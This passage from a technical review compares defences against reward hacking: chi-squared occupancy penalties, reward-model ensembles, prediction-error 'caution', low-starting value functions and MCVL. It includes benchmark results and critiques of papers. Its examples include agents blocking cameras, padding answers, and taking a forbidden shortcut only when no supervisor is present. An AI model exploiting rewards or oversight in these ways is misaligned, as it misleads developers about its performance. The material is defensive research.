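A chi-squared limit also restricts rare behaviour much more than KL does. Under a plain chi-squared penalty with a weight of 1 (without the square root in the theorem), the one-in-a-million exploit with its 20-point lead becomes 11 times as likely, which is still only about once in 90,000 answers. A brilliant answer that is equally rare and has the same lead also becomes only 11 times as likely.

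### How close this comes to a contrastive penalty

The method based on the theorem, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), trains a classifier to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. As with VICE and Rank2Reward, the classifier's output gives an estimate of the ratio $\mu/d$. The agent then trains on

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,\frac{\mu(s,a)}{d(s,a)}$$

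where $\lambda$ is the strictness. A contrastive penalty with a table of scores gives $y - \alpha(\mu/d - 1)$. If the reference policy's states serve as the data and $\alpha = \lambda/\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the two formulas differ only by a constant. The rare good route of the mug robot loses points under both.

ORPO stores the deduction in a separate classifier, whereas a contrastive penalty changes the reward model itself. With ORPO, penalizing a blocked camera therefore can't change the reward model's scores for similar recorded frames. But the reward model remains just as exploitable, so anyone who later uses it to train another agent or to choose among answers needs a new limit. Both methods need fresh samples from the agent throughout training. ORPO also needs a reference policy that developers can run, while a contrastive penalty can use a fixed dataset instead.

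### Results in five environments

*Correlated Proxies* tested these limits on the agent with the same four kinds of task as PBRR (traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomatoes) and with a language model. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and insulin in thousands.

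| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

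Without a limit, every agent performed far worse than its reference policy. The chi-squared limit closed about 85 percent of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. The KL penalty on actions did not clearly help in either the insulin or the pandemic task. For the language model, a whole answer counts as one action, so limiting actions is the same as limiting states. The small advantage of chi-squared over KL in this task is within the variation between runs.

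These results use each method's best setting, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. In theory, the right strictness is $\sigma_R\sqrt{1-c^2}$, and developers could estimate it by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. Choosing $\alpha$ for a contrastive penalty is harder because there is no such formula for it.

Opryshko and colleagues object that the best policy may be too different from the reference. They tested this on four gridworlds with three fixed policies: a safe reference, one that hacks the reward, and one trained on the true reward. For each of ten runs, they calculated whether the limit could be set so that the policy trained on the true reward ranked above the other two. When the policies chose actions with some randomness throughout, such a setting existed in every run in one world and in no runs in the other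 three. When the policies almost always took their preferred action, a chi-squared limit had a workable setting in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of runs in the four worlds. The test only ranked finished policies, without training any, so a limit might still have brought smaller improvements in these worlds. In *Correlated Proxies*, a limit brought a large improvement in the tomato world.

### A strict limit before further training

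Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy that has stayed close to trusted data can be an unsafe starting point for further training. They trained three versions of Qwen3, a language model with 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of chat preferences. The versions used $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its reference. They then trained each version on school maths problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and separately tracked the share of correct answers.

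They measured hacking by tracking the growth of the learned reward and of accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and adding up the gaps over the training run whenever reward had grown more. The totals rose with strictness, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They propose that strict training narrows the range of the model's answers, that different reward models' scores for those answers differ more, and that further training quickly exploits the differences.

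The evidence for this is weak. Three settings in random order would show a perfect upward trend one time in six, so the reported $p < 0.05$ can't be right. The variety of the models' word choices, measured as entropy, was nearly the same in all three versions, and by the appendix's derivation it should rise with strictness, not fall. The strictest version's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other versions' answers were, although the three reward models did disagree more about them, with an average spread of 2.09 compared with 1.80 for the least strict version.

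The measure is also fragile. The gap was negative for most of the training, and the total ignores all negative gaps. For the least strict version, the gap at one point reached about −3 million, which suggests that the reward it was divided by started close to zero. The penalty during the maths training also grew with $\beta$, so the versions differed in two ways.

The experiment tested only constrained policies. The three reward models had no conservative term, and the agent trained on their plain average. Sahoo and colleagues say conservative Q-learning follows the same logic, but they didn't test it or any other penalised score. Penalised value functions have a separate problem with later training because they are too pessimistic, which Cal-QL corrects.

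### Disagreement between reward models

Measuring uncertainty lets developers lower the score of an individual answer without comparing how often two policies give it. They can train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained from different random starts or on different samples of the data. A cautious score for an answer is the average of the models' scores minus a multiple of their spread, or the lowest of those scores.

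Suppose five models score a frame with a blocked camera at 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The average is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.37, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves about 0.1. As with PEPO, this method misses errors that come from data the models share. If all five learned to reward padding and score a padded answer between 0.88 and 0.92, the score after subtraction is still about 0.88.

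Coste and colleagues used ensembles against overoptimisation in 2023, and Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) cite both studies in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They also object to the cost of ensembles, since a good reward model is about as expensive to train as a language model and most organisations train only one per field.

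Unlike a contrastive penalty, an ensemble needs no samples from the agent and can catch an exploit before anyone has seen it. It also doesn't penalize a rare good answer if the models agree on it. But an ensemble works poorly against errors that its models share. A contrastive penalty partly avoids this problem because it lowers the score of whatever the agent overuses, even if every model would have overrated it. Neither method helps much against an exploit that is already common in the data.

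### Caution: how surprising an answer looks inside the reward model

Yu, Wu and Block estimate uncertainty with a single reward model. Their method, caution, subtracts a small network's prediction error from the reward. This reverses a technique from exploration research, in which a "curious" agent gets extra reward in states where such a network makes poor predictions, since poor predictions suggest that the state is new.

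The small network, or predictor, learns to reproduce the numbers that the reward model computes internally at its tenth layer. It trains on ordinary answers that the language model wrote to a set of training problems, so it needs prompts but no labels. It predicts well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones. When the system later chooses among $N$ answers, it picks the one with the highest

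$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's internal representation of the answer and $P$ is the prediction. The reward model and the language model stay unchanged, and the extra computation per answer is about the same as for scoring it.

In the main experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best $N$ and then at $N = 512$. The predictor trained only on GSM8K's school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard includes tasks outside maths.

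| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Prediction error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline, and its lead at 512 answers was 9.6 points. The paper's headline figure of 15.5 percent is a relative gain that compares caution's best result with the ordinary method's last one. On both harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Any use of the reward model did harm there because it was so unreliable, so these results point more to a poor reward model than to a good way of combining reward with familiarity.

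In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, although the answer left out the required final line with the result. Caution moved it to 996th place. On another problem, caution raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Part of the improvement may therefore come from enforcing the format, which a few lines of code could also do.

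In one test, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.0 percent when the predictor had to reproduce the reward model's internal numbers, but at most 74.9 percent when it had to reproduce the output of a random network. Larger predictors reproduced the internal numbers more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, probably because they also predicted well for unusual answers. For a simplified case, Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary selection by a margin that grows with $N$, assuming that the reward model errs only along unfamiliar directions.

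A contrastive penalty would need new rounds of reward model training to give similar protection, and PET draws 64 answers per prompt for that training. Caution avoids this extra training and sampling, but it is never updated in response to a new exploit. The experiments only use it to choose among answers from an unchanged language model. An agent trained on the cautious score could search for answers that score well on both networks, and this search might exploit the predictor, which is itself a learned score.

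### Value functions that start low

Developers can make a value function more cautious through the design of its network. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience* (Chang, Gupta and Gupta, 2022) describes the problem in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to open a microwave. The recordings contained 24 numbers per time step for the gripper's position and the state of the objects, but not the commands that moved the arm.

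Q-learning needs actions, which were missing, so a network learned to predict the next moment from the current moment and a code from a small set. The code that gave the best prediction was used as the action. Q-learning then produced a value function $V$, and a new agent received $V(s') - V(s)$ at each step in addition to the reward for opening the door.

The agent learned the task poorly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to falsely high values for states outside the recordings, though they did not measure which states the agent sought. Their explanation is plausible because their formula leaves out the discount factor. If the robot moves from a state valued at 0 to one falsely valued at 5 and stays there, it gains 5 points and keeps them. With $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, it would lose them over the later steps.

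They tried two remedies. One is a density model, which estimates how common a state is in the data. Theirs was a mixture of two normal distributions over the gripper's position, and wherever it gave a state a probability below 1 percent, they set the value to 0. The other remedy changes how the network computes the value:

$$V(s) = 1 - \|\phi(s)\|$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector of numbers that the network outputs, and $\|\phi(s)\|$ is its length. The value is high only if all the numbers are close to zero. Training moves them close to zero for good states in the data, but in an unfamiliar state they are more or less arbitrary. If there are 100 outputs and each varies by about 0.1 around zero, the length is about 1 and the value is about 0.

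Agents solved the task consistently with either remedy, and neither was clearly better in the published curves. The density model was easy to fit because it covered only the gripper's position, but this also meant it would not detect a familiar gripper position combined with an impossible state of the microwave. A density model of whole camera images would be much harder to build. The gripper model also kept the robot in a smaller area, which may have made the task easier to learn for reasons unrelated to exploits.

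The other form adds almost no work and guarantees that no value exceeds 1, so throwing the mug in the four-state example could never have had a value of 5. It suits tasks with a single reward of 1 for success, where no true value exceeds 1. Below 1, it relies on the network's arbitrary outputs being large, which training does not ensure. A contrastive penalty takes more work because it has to find the overrated states, but it lowers their values whatever the network happened to output there.

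### Refusing to learn from an exploit

An agent could also discard experience that would teach it to hack. The method of Opryshko and colleagues, modification-considering value learning (MCVL), tests a new transition as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, store the transition and continue.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
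3. Let both copies act, and estimate their returns with the agent's current reward model and value function.
4. Store the transition if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If not, discard it and restart the episode.

When the agent in the box-moving world first presses the faulty cell, it receives 5 points, much more than its reward model predicts. The copy of the agent that trains on this transition starts pressing the cell instead of moving the box up. This behaviour scores worse under the current reward model, so the agent discards the transition.

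MCVL works only if the reward model and value function start out with sound estimates, so both are first trained on a seed dataset without exploits. Without this training, MCVL hacked as much as an ordinary agent. In the box world, 300 training steps on safe data were enough to prevent hacking in all ten runs, even though most agents had not yet learned the best safe policy.

The formal guarantee depends on the same estimates. If they are within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for both copies, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. When the copies act for $n$ steps in the true environment, the error is at most

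$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 steps, a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 1, $\varepsilon$ is about 1. The guarantee covers one transition at a time, so small losses could add up. And the largest error in any state is exactly what developers usually can't limit.

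MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven test environments, four gridworlds and three simulated robots, while ordinary agents hacked the reward. The robots' exploits included a hidden button worth 50 points and sensors that malfunctioned at high speed. However, freezing the reward model after the seed training and dropping the test did equally well in five of the seven environments. The test helped where the frozen model had errors. In one gridworld, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell that loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, and without the test the agent learned to take that path.

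Opryshko and colleagues also tried keeping the rejected transitions and giving them a large negative reward, which is closer to what a contrastive penalty does, but this worked less well than discarding them. Once the agent's memory contains many punished examples, a copy trained on a new exploit no longer learns to hack, so the test can't detect the exploit.

MCVL made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower on the robot tasks. Nearly all the experiments let the copies act in the true environment. A learned world model was good enough in the box world, but the tomato world needed a model that distinguished real watering from apparent watering.

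In these tests, the observed reward was faulty and the learned reward model was more trustworthy. MCVL offers little protection when the learned score itself overrates a state, which is the case a contrastive penalty is meant to correct. If the reward model already gives a blocked camera a score of 0.9, the copy that learns to block the camera gets a higher estimate, and the agent admits the transition.
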